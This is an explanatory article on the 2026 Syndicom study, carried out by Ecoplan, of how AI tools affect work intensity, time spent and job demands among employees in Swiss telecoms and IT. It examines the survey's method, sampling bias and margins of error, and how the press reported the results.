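# The 2026 Syndicom study of AI and working conditions in Swiss telecoms and IT

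## What the study is and who commissioned it

In September 2026 the Swiss union Syndicom published a study of how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work in telecoms, IT and three related industries. The research firm Ecoplan carried it out, and 492 employees completed its online questionnaire. Of these, 86% use AI tools, such as chat, translation or coding assistants, at least once a week. 52% said AI had made them more productive, but 46% said their work had become more intense, and 44% said they were more often unsure whether their own or the AI's results contained errors.

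These figures come from Ecoplan's final report, *Auswirkungen von künstlicher Intelligenz in den ICT-Branchen aus Sicht der Mitarbeitenden* (2026), whose title means roughly "effects of AI in the ICT (information and communications technology) sectors from the employees' point of view". The respondents were volunteers whom the union invited through its own channels, so the percentages describe them and not all employees in these industries. As Ecoplan's English version, the *Management Summary*, points out, the totals also don't show whether the people who feel more productive are the same ones who feel more rushed.

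### The union and its negotiating partners

Syndicom has around 30,000 members in 15 industries, which it groups into three sectors: logistics, ICT and media. It belongs to the Swiss Federation of Trade Unions and was formed in December 2010, when the communications union GEKO and the media union comedia merged. Many GEKO members worked for PTT, the old post and telephone company that became Swiss Post and Swisscom, and others for the telecoms company Sunrise or for Skyguide, which runs Swiss air traffic control. That history probably explains why a study of telecoms and IT also covers employers of air traffic controllers. Syndicom's mission statement, the *Leitbild* (2024), lists all five of the study's industries among the fields where the union is active.

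Much of the union's work is negotiating collective agreements (in German *Gesamtarbeitsverträge*, or GAV), which are contracts between employers and unions that set working conditions. Swisscom's agreement, for instance, covers probation, working hours and the recording of working time. Swiss law gives employees and their elected representatives some rights to information and a say in company decisions. According to Ecoplan, the agreements in the ICT sectors spell out these rights and extend them, in places to joint decision-making.

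In Switzerland, employers and unions that negotiate with each other are called social partners. When Sunrise announced an agreement with Syndicom that took effect in 2013, its then chief executive, Oliver Steil, said the company had found a "competent social partner" (Sunrise, 2012). The current agreement runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028 (Syndicom, *CLA Sunrise*), so it was less than a year old when the study came out.

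Swisscom's current agreement took effect on 1 January 2024. Syndicom negotiated it together with transfair, another employee association (Swisscom, 2023). It covers about 9,500 employees, according to Swisscom (2026). Such agreements matter for the study because several of the union's demands on AI concern what they should contain.

### Who paid, and whose view the report gives

Syndicom commissioned the study from Ecoplan, a research and consulting firm for economic and political questions with offices in Bern and Altdorf. Three of the union's sections (ICT Bern, ICT Zurich and Region Basel) helped fund it. The Ecoplan team was Fabienne Liechti, Urezza Caviezel and Mara Häusler. Teresa Dos Santos Lima-Matteo, who heads the union's ICT sector, and Carol Ghiggi, the sector's central secretary, took part for Syndicom. Union members also commented on drafts of the questionnaire.

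Employers had a smaller role in the study, which only Syndicom commissioned. Ecoplan interviewed seven experts, including Lisa Lamanna Merkt of Swisscom, who had represented the company at the signing of the 2024 collective agreement. Dos Santos Lima-Matteo represented Syndicom at the same signing, so people from both sides of the agreement contributed to the study.

Syndicom, which commissioned the study, has interests of its own. In its mission statement, written in 2011 and revised in 2024, the union already opposed a one-sided distribution of productivity gains and named IT, contact centres and network infrastructure among the fields where it could win new members. In *AI-related demands regarding the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), a paper for employers that draws on the study, Syndicom calls itself "the leading union in the ICT sector".

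Ecoplan notes at the front of the report that it gives the project team's view, which may differ from the client's. Syndicom writes on its *Study* page that requirements are "continually increasing" and that tasks are becoming more complex and demanding. Ecoplan's figures show a smaller change. When asked about particular activities, respondents said in 61% of their answers that the demands had stayed about the same, in 20% that they had risen, and in 11% that they had fallen. Increases outnumber decreases, but "continually increasing" is the union's interpretation. Where the two accounts differ, Ecoplan's is the better source for the findings, and Syndicom's for what the union wants done about them.

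The survey ran from 13 April to 12 May 2026, in German, French, Italian and English, and the final report is dated 26 August. Syndicom presented the results in Bern on Friday 4 September, with speakers from Swisscom, Sunrise and Microsoft, and issued a press release on Monday 7 September. *Come l'IA sta modificando la giornata lavorativa degli impiegati ICT* (2026), a news agency report published in Corriere del Ticino that Monday, mentions both events.

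Syndicom writes that the questionnaire drew on publications "current as of July 2026", but the survey had closed two months earlier. Ecoplan used its reading and interviews to design the questions and later to interpret the answers, so the most recent literature can only have informed the interpretation.

### Five industries that both make and use AI

The study covers employees of companies in five industries, which Ecoplan calls the ICT sectors:

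- telecoms
- IT, including Big Tech
- contact and call centres
- network infrastructure
- air traffic control

The definition goes by employer, not profession, so it includes a payroll clerk at a telecoms company but not a programmer at a bank. The group is therefore broader than "IT people", and the findings don't carry over directly to statistics on ICT occupations, which go by profession.

The study also covers air traffic control, although Skyguide told Ecoplan that it currently uses no AI in its operations. Answers from this industry presumably concern office work, IT and other support. Only 4% of respondents are from air traffic control, and Syndicom's own page about the study omits it from the list of industries.

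Ecoplan studied these industries because their companies develop AI applications, build them into other systems and run them, often for customers elsewhere in the economy, and also use AI in their own offices and call centres. Swisscom's staff, for example, have an in-house assistant called SwisscomGPT.

The survey mostly reflects the views of people who use AI, though they work in companies that both build and use it. Of the respondents, 81% said they actively use AI tools in their work. Only 9% help to provide or operate AI systems, 5% develop or train them, and 5% make strategic decisions about their use (people could choose more than one answer).

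### Why the questions are about activities

Most research on AI and jobs starts from occupations, often by estimating their AI exposure, the extent to which AI could technically assist with or take over their tasks. Ecoplan reviews several such estimates and finds them of limited use for its purpose. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robeert Seamans designed their 2021 measure not to distinguish between AI replacing people and helping them. The think tank Avenir Suisse applied a similar idea to Switzerland in 2024 and found high exposure among managers and many highly qualified specialists, who have good prospects of using AI as an aid. It found high exposure in secretarial and contact-centre work too, where AI is more likely to replace people. A high score therefore doesn't show whether AI is likely to help workers or replace them. Exposure also measures only what AI could do, and the AI company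 Anthropic found in 2026 that actual use lagged well behind.

While drafting the questionnaire, the team also found that job titles gave a poor picture of what people in these companies do. A job involves several activities, and AI may speed up one without affecting another. Ecoplan therefore drew up a list of 23 activities, such as software development, customer contact, and documentation. Each respondent chose up to five that were part of their work and reported, for each one, how often they used AI and what had changed.

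The drawback is that changes in activities can't be converted into changes in the number of jobs. If half of an employee's activities take less time, the survey can't show whether the employer will need fewer people in that role. Ecoplan accepts this limitation and doesn't forecast job gains or losses.

Four guiding questions shape the study:

1. Where and how do people use AI in their everyday work? This covers how common and how frequent its use is, for which activities, and with whose tools.
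2. How does AI change activities and the working day? Here Ecoplan looks at time, difficulty, productivity, quality, intensity and uncertainty.
3. Which skills and learning opportunities are becoming more important? This includes how people learn to use AI now and what support they would like.
4. How can companies and managers shape the change? The topics are rules, responsibilities, data protection, training and strategy.

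The fourth question differs from the others because a survey can't directly answer what companies could do. It can establish which rules employees know of, what they would like to have, and what plans the managers among them have heard about. Ecoplan also largely left aside the sensitive subject of how companies use AI to process data about their own staff. The questions on data protection are mainly about what employees may safely enter into an AI tool.

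### Workload, intensity, time and demands

Four ideas are easy to run together when people talk about AI and pressure at work. The survey has questions on three of them.

| Term | Meaning | What Ecoplan asked |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | How long an activity takes | For each chosen activity: more time, about the same, less, or can't judge |
| Demands | How difficult an activity is | For each chosen activity: more demanding, about the same, less demanding, or can't judge |
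| Work intensity | The pace of work | Whether work intensity has increased ("faster pace, less time per task") since AI became more important in the respondent's working day |
| Workload | The amount of work a person has to do | No question about whether it had changed |

A support agent who spends 400 minutes a day on calls, each with eight minutes of talking and two of writing notes, handles 40 calls. If AI writes the notes and another caller is always waiting, each call takes eight minutes and the agent handles 50. The workload rises by a quarter. The work also becomes more intense, because the calls come faster and the pauses for note-taking are gone. If the company also gives the simple questions to a chatbot, the agent is left with the awkward calls, so the demands rise as well.

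The numbers are invented, but the elements come from Ecoplan's expert interviews. Automatic summaries can reduce the work after a call, and some centres already let virtual systems handle standard requests. Staff still tend to give advice and handle unusual technical cases.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. If the agent's manager had kept the target at 40 calls, each call would still have taken less time, but the workload would not have changed and the agent would have had 80 minutes a day for something else. Harder calls may also run longer and use up the time the AI saved. The employer mostly decides what happens to the saved time, which is why a union takes an interest in it.

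The survey covered work intensity, but not whether people have more work to do than before. The closest item was a statement that one's workload would be hardly manageable without AI, and 25% of respondents agreed. This measures how much people depend on the tools, since someone could agree even if their workload had not changed in years.

The statement on intensity is also ambiguous, because "less time per task" could mean that the employer allows less time or that the task gets done sooner. Most people who agreed probably had a faster and tighter working day in mind, since the statement opens with "work intensity has increased". But some may have been reporting a time saving they were happy with.

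Press coverage blurred the distinction further. In the Italian agency report in Corriere del Ticino, employees describe a growing "intensità lavorativa" (work intensity), and Netzwoche's trade magazine article *KI belastet Arbeitnehmende in der ICT-Branche* (2026) also uses "Arbeitsintensität", the German equivalent. The English agency version, Swissinfo's *Swiss union analyses AI impact on telecoms staff*, has "a growing workload" instead. Anyone who read only the English version would conclude that respondents had reported having more to do, which the survey did not ask them.

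## How the survey was done and how far its results carry

Ecoplan drafted a questionnaire based on reading and interviews, tested it, and then opened it online. Nearly all the study's figures come from that survey.

### From the reading list to the questionnaire

The bibliography has 14 entries, published between 2017 and 2026. They include estimates of AI exposure, analyses of job advertisements, surveys of employers and a forecast of demand for ICT specialists. Few of these sources are based on asking employees about their own work, a gap Ecoplan wanted to fill.

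Four of the seven experts spoke from a company's point of view: one from Swisscom, one from Sunrise and two from contact-centre providers. The others were a researcher from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), a specialist in workplace learning and an economist who studies digitalisation and the labour market. None of the seven represented network infrastructure, air traffic control or Big Tech.

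Ecoplan then revised the questionnaire in several rounds with Syndicom and a sounding board of union members. The appendix names ten of these members, of whom eight work at Swisscom, one at Sunrise and one at the network company Cablex. All ten are staff representatives or hold office on union committees, and four sit on Syndicom's central board. Members from Google and other Big Tech companies also took part but are not named.

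These people know the work, which must have helped with the list of activities. They also have a stake in the results, and the questionnaire covers strain in more detail than benefit. One block has 13 statements that begin "since AI has become more important in my working day". Three describe benefits (more enjoyment, higher productivity, more confidence), nine describe strains such as time pressure or missed breaks, and one concerns thinking more often about one's professional future. Who proposed each statement is unknown. Anyone summarising the results has more strains than benefits to list, though the imbalance doesn't inflate any single percentage.

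The wording matters more. The statement on work intensity described an increase, so people whose work had become calmer and people who had noticed no change could only disagree. The questions on time spent and demands were better because they offered answers in both directions.

Some statements also combine two concepts, although the American Association for Public Opinion Research, or AAPOR (2022), advises survey designers to ask about one at a time. The statement on errors covers doubts about both one's own results and the AI's, so nobody can tell how many of the 44% who agreed had mainly the AI in mind.

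Before the launch, Ecoplan ran a pretest to check whether people understood the questions, whether the answer options fitted, whether the filters worked and how long the survey took. The team also checked the language of the translations.

### How people came to take part

The survey was open for 30 days. Syndicom invited people to take part through its newsletters, an intranet, flyers and social media. The link received 1,167 visits, and 492 people finished the survey.

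Completed questionnaires amounted to 42% of visits to the survey link. The response rate, meaning the share of invited people who completed the questionnaire, can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people were invited. It was probably well below 42%, since many people who saw a flyer or other invitation presumably never opened the link. The number of visits may also exceed the number of visitors, because one person may have opened the link twice, first on a phone and later on a computer.

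Ecoplan analysed only the 492 completed questionnaires. Respondents could skip individual questions, so the number of answers varies slightly between results. The team rated the data quality as high and found no question that people had systematically left blank.

Survey researchers call this a nonprobability sample. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list, and everyone on it has a known chance of selection. The Swiss HR Barometer, a regular survey of employees in all industries, works that way. Its 2022 and 2024 editions used the Federal Statistical Office's sampling register, according to the University of Lucerne's *Data description*. Netzwoche's *Beschäftigte sorgen sich bei KI eher um den Arbeitsmarkt* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition questioned 1,597 employees between March and June. That period overlapped with the Syndicom survey.

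Without such a list, it is hard even to define who is missing. A US government research office, OPRE (2024), makes this general point about nonprobability samples in a brief. Ecoplan had this problem because it had no complete data on the workforce of the five industries or on the people the invitations had reached.

### Who answered

The typical respondent is an experienced man at a very large company.

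| Characteristic | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Industry | Telecoms 50%, IT 28%, contact and call centres 12%, network infrastructure 4%, air traffic control 4%, other 1% |
| Company size | More than 10,000 staff 60%, 1,000 to 3,999 staff 18%, other sizes the rest |
| Age | 47 on average |
| Gender | Men 75%, women 19%, non-binary 1%, no answer 5% |
| Time with employer | Up to 2 years 10%, 3 to 5 years 16%, 6 to 10 years 17%, more than 10 years 58% |
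| Education | University or doctorate 45%, higher vocational training 24%, vocational training or school-leaving diploma 27%, compulsory school 2%, still in apprenticeship 1% |
| Management | 18% have a management role |

About 20 respondents work in network infrastructure and about 20 in air traffic control, too few to draw conclusions about either industry. Only 14 respondents work in companies with fewer than 50 staff, so the survey includes almost no employees of small IT firms, which may have neither an in-house AI assistant nor written rules.

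The survey also reached few young people. Ecoplan published only the average age, but about five respondents were apprentices and only one in ten had been with their employer for two years or less. This gap is serious because the report singles out entry-level work as needing attention, since AI can take over the simple tasks on which beginners used to learn. The survey provides little evidence of how beginners themselves see this.

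Telecoms respondents make up half the sample, so the overall results are often close to the telecoms results. Many of them presumably work at Swisscom, but the report gives no breakdown by employer, union membership, language or region. Readers therefore cannot compare Syndicom members with non-members or check whether French- and Italian-speaking Switzerland are properly represented.

### Which way the bias probably runs

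Ecoplan writes in its English summary that the results "cannot be extrapolated to all employees in the industries examined". Syndicom left this warning off its study page, and some of the press overlooked it or gave it little prominence. In *86 Prozent der ICT-Fachkräfte arbeiten wöchentlich mit KI*, Swiss IT Magazine applies the 86% to ICT professionals in general in the headline and mentions only in the last paragraph that such a projection isn't possible. It also confuses the 87 managers who responded to the survey with the experts Ecoplan interviewed beforehand. Netzwoche reported the sample size and the large share of big employers, but opened with a statement about ICT professionals as a whole.

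The main reason for the warning is self-selection. Ecoplan suspects that people with a particular interest in AI, or with strong good or bad experiences of it, were more likely to take part. NORC, a US research organisation, similarly finds in *Using nonprobability survey samples can be dangerous gamble* that nonprobability samples usually tilt towards people who are more engaged, more opinionated and more digitally connected. The survey therefore probably overstates the share of weekly AI users and understates the share of people who have noticed no change.

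Too many AI users in the sample would affect both of the study's best-known figures, though not equally. Among people who use AI several times a week or more, 58% said they had become more productive and 49% said their work had become more intense. The figures were 14% and 26% among those who use it less than once a week, and 0% and 28% among those who never use it.

If the survey over-recruited AI enthusiasts, it would exaggerate the benefit of AI more than the strain, and could even reverse their order. In the survey, 79% of respondents were frequent users, 52% reported higher productivity and 46% reported higher intensity. If, to take invented shares, 60% of employees across these industries were frequent users, 20% occasional users and 20% non-users, and each group answered as it did in the survey, 38% of all employees would report higher productivity and 40% higher intensity. The calculation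 is rough because the survey included only 36 occasional users and 26 non-users, but it is a reason not to make much of the gap between 52% and 46%.

Recruitment through a union probably biases the results in another direction, raising the figures on intensity and stress. NORC notes that a sample takes on the biases of the networks used for recruiting. People who read a union's newsletter or follow it on social media may be more alert to pressure at work than their colleagues, and those who feel under strain have a reason to answer a union's survey. The bias is likely to be strongest on questions about the union's own role. Many of the 71% who call it important to involve the social partners, for example, may already be union members.

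If younger employees use AI more, the sample's skew towards older employees could counteract its bias towards AI users, but nobody can say by how much.

Researchers often try to correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. Ecoplan lacked the population data to do this. Weighting by industry alone might not have changed much. In telecoms, 48% reported higher productivity, compared with 64% in IT and 47% in contact centres. If IT made up half of the workforce and the other two a quarter each (again invented shares), the total would rise from 52% to about 56%. The industries differ less on intensity, where the total would go from 46% to about 48%. But weighting by industry, age or gender wouldn't remove the more worrying bias, because a 30-year-old programmer who answers a union's survey about AI may still differ from one who doesn't.

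### What a single round of self-reports can measure

All the answers are respondents' own judgements. Asking people is a sensible way to learn about feelings, such as whether they are under pressure, but it is weaker for time and productivity, because people can believe they are working faster when they aren't. Ecoplan didn't compare the answers with working-time records, call logs or output.

Enthusiasm may also bias the answers. According to Ecoplan, 77% said they use AI out of personal interest and enjoyment of new technology, and almost as many believe that others expect them to use it. Both groups have some reason to rate the tools favourably. The survey's anonymity should have reduced this bias, at least in the second group, since nobody had to fear that their manager would read a critical answer.

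The answers about change also depend on memory. Each respondent answered once, in April or May 2026, and compared the present with a time before AI became important in their work. The questionnaire set no date for that time, so a programmer may have thought back to 2023 and a call-centre agent to the previous winter. Surveying the same people twice would have measured change better, and a second survey could still measure change since spring 2026.

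Finally, the survey has no comparison group. Work can also become more intense because a company reorganises, leaves vacancies open or takes on more customers, and respondents had to separate these causes from AI themselves. Even among the roughly 26 people who never use AI, 28% agreed that their work had become more intense since AI became more important in their working day. AI may have affected them indirectly, through faster colleagues or higher targets, or they may have been describing a trend that has little to do with AI. Ecoplan therefore says that comparisons within the sample don't establish cause and effect.

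### How small groups weaken a figure

Even a random sample gives only approximate results, because another draw would include different people. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the 95% margin of error, which is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and the table shows it for that case.

| Group | People | Margin if the sample were random |
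|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 492 | ± 4 points |
| Telecoms | about 245 | ± 6 points |
| IT | about 140 | ± 8 points |
| Managers | 87 | ± 11 points |
| Contact centres | about 60 | ± 13 points |
| People who never use AI | about 26 | ± 19 points |
| Companies with fewer than 50 staff | 14 | ± 26 points |

This is only an illustration, because the sample isn't random. AAPOR (2016) lists the formula among the common ways to express precision for nonprobability samples. But the pollster Gary Langer reminded AAPOR's conference in May 2026 that the association has called a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading" (Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*). The margin covers only the chance variation that comes from drawing a sample. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, point out that in election polls it leaves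 out other errors, such as those from people who don't respond. The real uncertainty in the Syndicom survey is therefore larger than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

The margins of error still help identify differences that are too small to rely on. In IT, 64% reported higher productivity, against 48% in telecoms. Chance alone would rarely produce a 16-point gap between groups of this size, since the margin of error for the difference is about 10 points. On work intensity, the figures were 51% in IT and 45% in telecoms, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

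Of the 26 non-users, 14 (54%) feel pressed to deliver results faster with the help of AI, compared with 42% of frequent users. With so few non-users, the margin of error for the difference is about 20 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

The results for single activities need the same care. Between 24 people (for HR and recruiting) and 129 people (for operations and monitoring) rated how often they use AI in each activity. The 1,684 ratings come from at most 492 people. Someone who rates several activities probably rates them similarly, so the ratings carry less information than ratings from 1,684 separate people would.

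The groups are apparently smaller still for time spent and demands, because Ecoplan seems to have counted answers only from people who use AI at least rarely in the activity concerned. Of the 24 people in HR and recruiting, 8% (two people) never use AI for it, and the published shares for time spent (5%, 55% and 41%) correspond to 1, 12 and 9 of the remaining 22. Finance and administration fit the same pattern. If so, the overall figures on time and demands describe only work in which people use AI, and leave out roughly a fifth of the activities respondents chose.

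### Two oddities in the published report

The July 2026 cut-off for the literature falls after the end of the survey. Ecoplan itself writes that publications up to that date fed into the questionnaire, so the wording on Syndicom's website isn't the union's mistake. Ecoplan dates the expert interviews to the same period, so some of them may also have come too late to inform the questionnaire. This seems to matter little, because only one of the 14 works in the bibliography, a study by Anthropic, is from 2026, and the other 13 were available before the survey began.

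The second is in an appendix table showing how time spent and demands had changed for each of the 23 activities. The row for team leadership gives the same four figures (6%, 59%, 24% and 11%) for both time spent and demands. No other row repeats its figures, so this may be a copying error. The figures for time spent are probably correct, since the main text also says that 24% of team leaders spend less time on this activity. As a figure for demands, the 24% would mean that leading a team had become more demanding for almost a quarter of them. It is better left unused until Ecoplan confirms it.

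## Which tasks AI is used for, and whether they take less time

Of the respondents, 53% use AI tools every day and another 33% at least once a week, which adds up to the 86% that the press quoted. A further 7% use them less often and 6% never do. The question covered only tools that people use deliberately, not software in which AI runs in the background.

Ecoplan asked separately how people come into contact with AI at work. 81% actively use AI tools, 45% work with software in which AI runs in the background (automatic minutes, spam filters, ticketing), and 32% check, correct or assess results that AI produced wholly or in part. The 45% may be too low, because people don't always notice such features. The 81% also looks slightly low. Since 86% use AI tools every week, at least 5% of respondents must have overlooked that option in the list.

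Only 31 people reported no contact with AI. About half of them said it wasn't relevant to their work. Around a third each named a lack of interest, doubts about the reliability of the results, or worries about data protection.

How often people use AI depends more on the kind of work than on the industry. Of the 25 respondents who work mainly with data and AI, 88% use it daily, compared with 38% of the 108 who work mainly in operations, infrastructure, networks and support. In contact centres, 62% use AI daily, but 10% (about six people) never use it, the largest share of any group.

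These figures are high by Swiss standards, though the comparison is loose. According to the Federal Statistical Office's *In der KI-begeisterten Schweiz nimmt Desinformation zu* (2025), 31% of people aged 15 to 88 used generative AI for work in spring 2025. That survey included schoolchildren and pensioners, and it took place a year before Ecoplan's. Swissinfo's *Four out of five people in Switzerland use AI* reports that a newer survey, the Digimonitor, puts AI use for any purpose at 80% of the population, double the figure two years earlier. But the Digimonitor also counts the AI mode in ordinary search engines, so its measure is much broader than weekly use of a tool for work.

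### Mostly for explanations and checking

Ecoplan asked about four ways of using AI. The table adds up the answers "daily" and "several times a week".

| Use of AI | IT | Telecoms | Contact centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having specialist questions explained | 71% | 58% | 55% |
| Checking one's own work | 64% | 55% | 49% |
| Developing content together with AI | 58% | 41% | 25% |
| Letting AI largely carry out a task | 43% | 31% | 33% |

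The last row covers standardised tasks and jobs such as rephrasing, summarising or translating a text, but not the automation of whole work processes, which Ecoplan left out. The share who never hand over a task in this way is 42% in telecoms and 45% in contact centres.

Ecoplan writes that contact-centre staff let AI carry out tasks less often than others, which is true compared with IT staff but hardly true compared with telecoms staff. The share who let AI carry out tasks every day is highest in contact centres, at 21%, against 19% in IT and 13% in telecoms. The contact-centre group has only about 60 people, so the difference could be due to chance, but it would fit a job in which AI writes up one call after another.

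A survey by the staffing company Adecco suggests that people delegate more to AI than the Syndicom study indicates. Adecco questioned 1,022 employees in Switzerland in June and July 2026, and 71% said they use AI agents, meaning applications that carry out tasks on their own. A year earlier it was 47%, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten verbreiten sich im Schweizer Arbeitsalltag* (2026). Employees in general are unlikely to delegate more to AI than people in telecoms and IT do, so many of Adecco's respondents probably counted any capable assistant as an agent. Part of the difference could also be real, since Adecco asked a little later and the tools are changing quickly.

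### Whose tools people use

Most people use AI tools that their employer provides. 76% use company-owned tools, such as SwisscomGPT, myAI or Sunny, and 54% use external tools that the company provides or licenses. 25% use free external tools of their own choice, and 13% use paid ones. People could give several answers, so these last two groups may overlap, and the share who use at least one self-chosen tool is between 25% and 38%.

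Having company-owned AI tools doesn't seem to stop people from using others. Telecoms has the highest share of people using company-owned tools (85%) and the highest share using free tools they found themselves (29%). In contact centres, the shares are 67% and 13%.

Ecoplan warns against reading the self-chosen tools as a sign that people break the rules, because it didn't ask whether employers allow such tools or why people use them. Some employers do allow them. In *Trust* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm EY, 29% of respondents from Swiss companies said that staff may use external AI tools with private accounts under certain conditions, and 8% said that private accounts were the only option. Only 3% said their company provided no AI tools and banned external ones. The survey's 604 respondents work in companies of all sizes, 30% of them in firms with more than 10,000 employees (EY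 (2026)), half the share in the Syndicom survey.

According to Swissinfo's *AI employed by 77% of Swiss workers*, about half of the respondents to a KPMG survey admitted to using AI against company rules. Presumably only some of the tools that employees in the Syndicom survey chose themselves are permitted, but the proportion can't be estimated. This matters to a union because an employee who pastes customer data into a forbidden tool risks more than one who pastes it into an approved one.

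### Why they use it

The most common reasons for using AI were personal interest and the belief that others expect it. That belief was somewhat more common in telecoms (80%) and IT (78%) than in contact centres (70%). Fewer people, between 37% and 42% depending on the industry, said they use AI because many others around them do.

Of the respondents, 69% agreed that AI lets them complete tasks in considerably less time, and 63% that it improves the quality of their results. A smaller share, 25%, said they could hardly manage their workload without it. This share varies more between industries, from 33% in IT to 23% in telecoms and 15% in contact centres. The gap between IT and contact centres is larger than chance would normally produce in groups of this size. It could be because programmers have made AI a bigger part of their routine than call-centre staff have, or because their deadlines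 are already set on the assumption that they use it.

### Use by activity

A person who uses AI every day doesn't necessarily use it for most of their work. Respondents said how often they use AI for each activity they had chosen, from "always" to "never". The table shows 11 of the 23 activities.

| Activity | People | Use AI always or often | Never use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development and integration | 30 | 87% | 7% |
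| Communication, marketing and content | 26 | 73% | 0% |
| Software and application development | 105 | 67% | 10% |
| Law, data protection and compliance | 25 | 52% | 16% |
| Requirements and process analysis | 107 | 45% | 19% |
| Documentation and knowledge management | 125 | 40% | 11% |
| Customer contact in contact centres and customer service | 102 | 39% | 21% |
| Network and telecoms operation | 60 | 23% | 30% |
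| Team leadership | 85 | 22% | 36% |
| Data management and databases | 48 | 21% | 38% |
| Operations, monitoring and incident management | 129 | 17% | 36% |

Adding up all 23 rows of Ecoplan's table shows that respondents use AI always or often in about 37% of the activities they chose, and never in about 20%. Most respondents use an AI tool every week, but in most of these activities they use it only occasionally or never.

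AI is most common in work that consists of producing text or code, and least common in running systems, managing data and leading people. Operations and monitoring, the activity respondents chose most often, has the lowest regular use. Ecoplan says companies might not use AI even where it is technically possible because the systems make mistakes, aren't connected to company software and data, are restricted by law, or produce results that someone has to check. All four reasons could plausibly apply to people who keep a telephone network running, but Ecoplan didn't ask these respondents for their reasons.

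The highest figure, 87%, should be read with some caution because it comes from 30 people and because the work itself involves AI. This work includes developing models, writing and testing prompts, and building AI functions into customer databases or ticket systems. Someone who spends the day testing a chatbot is using AI all day, whether or not it speeds up the job. In software development, AI is usually an aid to making something else, so the 67% for that activity is a better indication of how much people use AI as a working tool.

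### What the activity ratings count

For each activity they chose, respondents also said how AI had changed the time spent and the demands. Each answer is an activity rating. Respondents chose between three and four activities on average. The totals count these ratings, so someone who chose five activities counts five times as much as someone who chose one.

| | Less or lower | About the same | More or higher | Can't judge |
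|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 36% | 47% | 8% | 10% |
| Demands | 11% | 61% | 20% | 7% |

When the time spent on a task had changed, it had usually fallen. Savings were most common in communication and marketing (58% of ratings), software development (49%), AI development (48%), data analysis (46%) and documentation (45%). Answers were more divided for law and data protection, where 40% (eight people) reported spending less time and 20% (four people) reported spending more.

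The 36% is consistent with the 69% of people who say AI lets them finish tasks in considerably less time, because the 36% is a share of ratings, not of people. Suppose ten people rate four activities each, and seven of them save time on two of their four. Then 70% of the people save time, but only 14 of the 40 ratings, or 35%, show a time saving.

The wording probably adds to the difference, because a task can be much smaller than an activity. If AI translates an email in seconds, that task takes less time, but the weekly hours spent on customer contact may hardly change.

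The question is ambiguous because "time spent" can mean the time for each piece of work or the total over a week. A support agent who now takes more but shorter calls could reasonably answer either "less" or "about the same". Some of the 47% may therefore have saved time on each piece of work and used it to do more. Their number is unknown because respondents didn't say which meaning they had in mind.

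Ecoplan also did not ask how much time people save. A rating of "less" could mean a saving of two minutes a day or half the working week, so the 36% cannot be converted into hours. Adecco did ask about amounts, and its Swiss respondents with well-integrated AI tools reported saving 60% more time per working day than those whose tools were less well integrated into their work. As Netzwoche notes, these savings are also self-reported, and better integration may not have caused the difference.

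### People who never use AI seem to be missing

The totals also depend on who answered. Judging by the figures for HR and recruiting, people who never use AI for an activity apparently didn't rate its effect on time and demands.

The time ratings for other activities also seem to exclude people who never use AI for them. In law and data protection, 25% of those who rated the time called it unchanged. That share is impossible with 25 people, since six would be 24% and seven 28%, but it is possible with 20. Four of the 25 never use AI there, and one more presumably skipped the question. In data management, 18 of 48 people never use AI, and the published shares correspond to 3, 14, 11 and 2 of the other 30. In communication and marketing, all 26 people use AI, and the shares fit the full group.

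This is an inference from rounded figures, which Ecoplan could easily confirm or correct. If it is right, the "47% unchanged" are activities in which people use AI but see no difference in the time taken, rather than mostly activities AI hasn't reached.

That makes the 47% more sobering for anyone who expects AI to save time wherever people use it. However, about a fifth of the remaining ratings come from people who rarely use AI for the activity and so could hardly expect much change.

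An estimate of how far AI has changed work as a whole should include the activities done without AI, which are about 340 of the 1,684. If the time these take has stayed the same, the share of activities with unchanged time rises from 47% to about 58%, and the share that take less time falls from 36% to about 29%. If their demands have also stayed the same, the share with unchanged demands rises from 61% to about 69%, and the share with higher demands falls from 20% to about 16%. These assumptions may not fully hold, because AI can also affect people who don't use it, for example when a colleague sends them more drafts to check.

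The missing answers also distort comparisons between activities. In operations and monitoring, 22 of the 83 people who gave a rating reported less time. That is 27%, fairly close to the 36% overall, but only 17% of all 129 people who do this work.

### Less time, higher demands

AI seems to have made activities quicker more often than easier. Respondents reported less time in 36% of ratings but lower demands in only 11%. Higher demands were almost twice as common as lower ones, a gap of 9 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, because the margin of error in a random sample would be about 5 points even if all of one person's ratings carried only as much information as a single rating.

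Most ratings show no change in difficulty. The agency report on Swissinfo leaves this out when it lists "higher demands" among the effects employees cite.

A task can take less time but become harder, because AI often takes over the easy part. Say a programmer used to spend 60 minutes writing a piece of code and 20 minutes checking it. Now she spends 15 minutes describing the problem, and AI writes the code almost at once. She then needs 40 minutes to check it, because she didn't write it and has to work out what it does. The job takes 55 minutes instead of 80, but checking takes up nearly three-quarters of that time instead of a quarter, and she has lost the routine typing that let her relax a little.

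The numbers are invented, but some of the experts described a similar shift to Ecoplan, in which people spend less of their work writing individual pieces of code and more of it defining problems, integrating systems and checking solutions. In other activities, AI can make the work less demanding as well as faster. Someone who struggles to word a newsletter, for example, may find it quicker and easier to start from a draft. In communication and marketing, 31% of ratings indicate lower demands, the highest share of any activity.

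Ecoplan published the answers on time and on demands separately, so it isn't clear whether the same people reported both less time and higher demands. Anywhere from none to 20% of all ratings could combine the two. Ecoplan has the data to cross-tabulate the questions, which would give the actual share.

Three activities show how differently this can turn out. The remaining answers in each row were "can't judge".

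| Activity | Less time | Same time | More time | Less demanding | Same demands | More demanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and application development | 49% | 38% | 6% | 20% | 53% | 26% |
| Customer contact | 35% | 41% | 14% | 9% | 63% | 17% |
| Network and telecoms operation | 17% | 61% | 12% | 5% | 69% | 19% |

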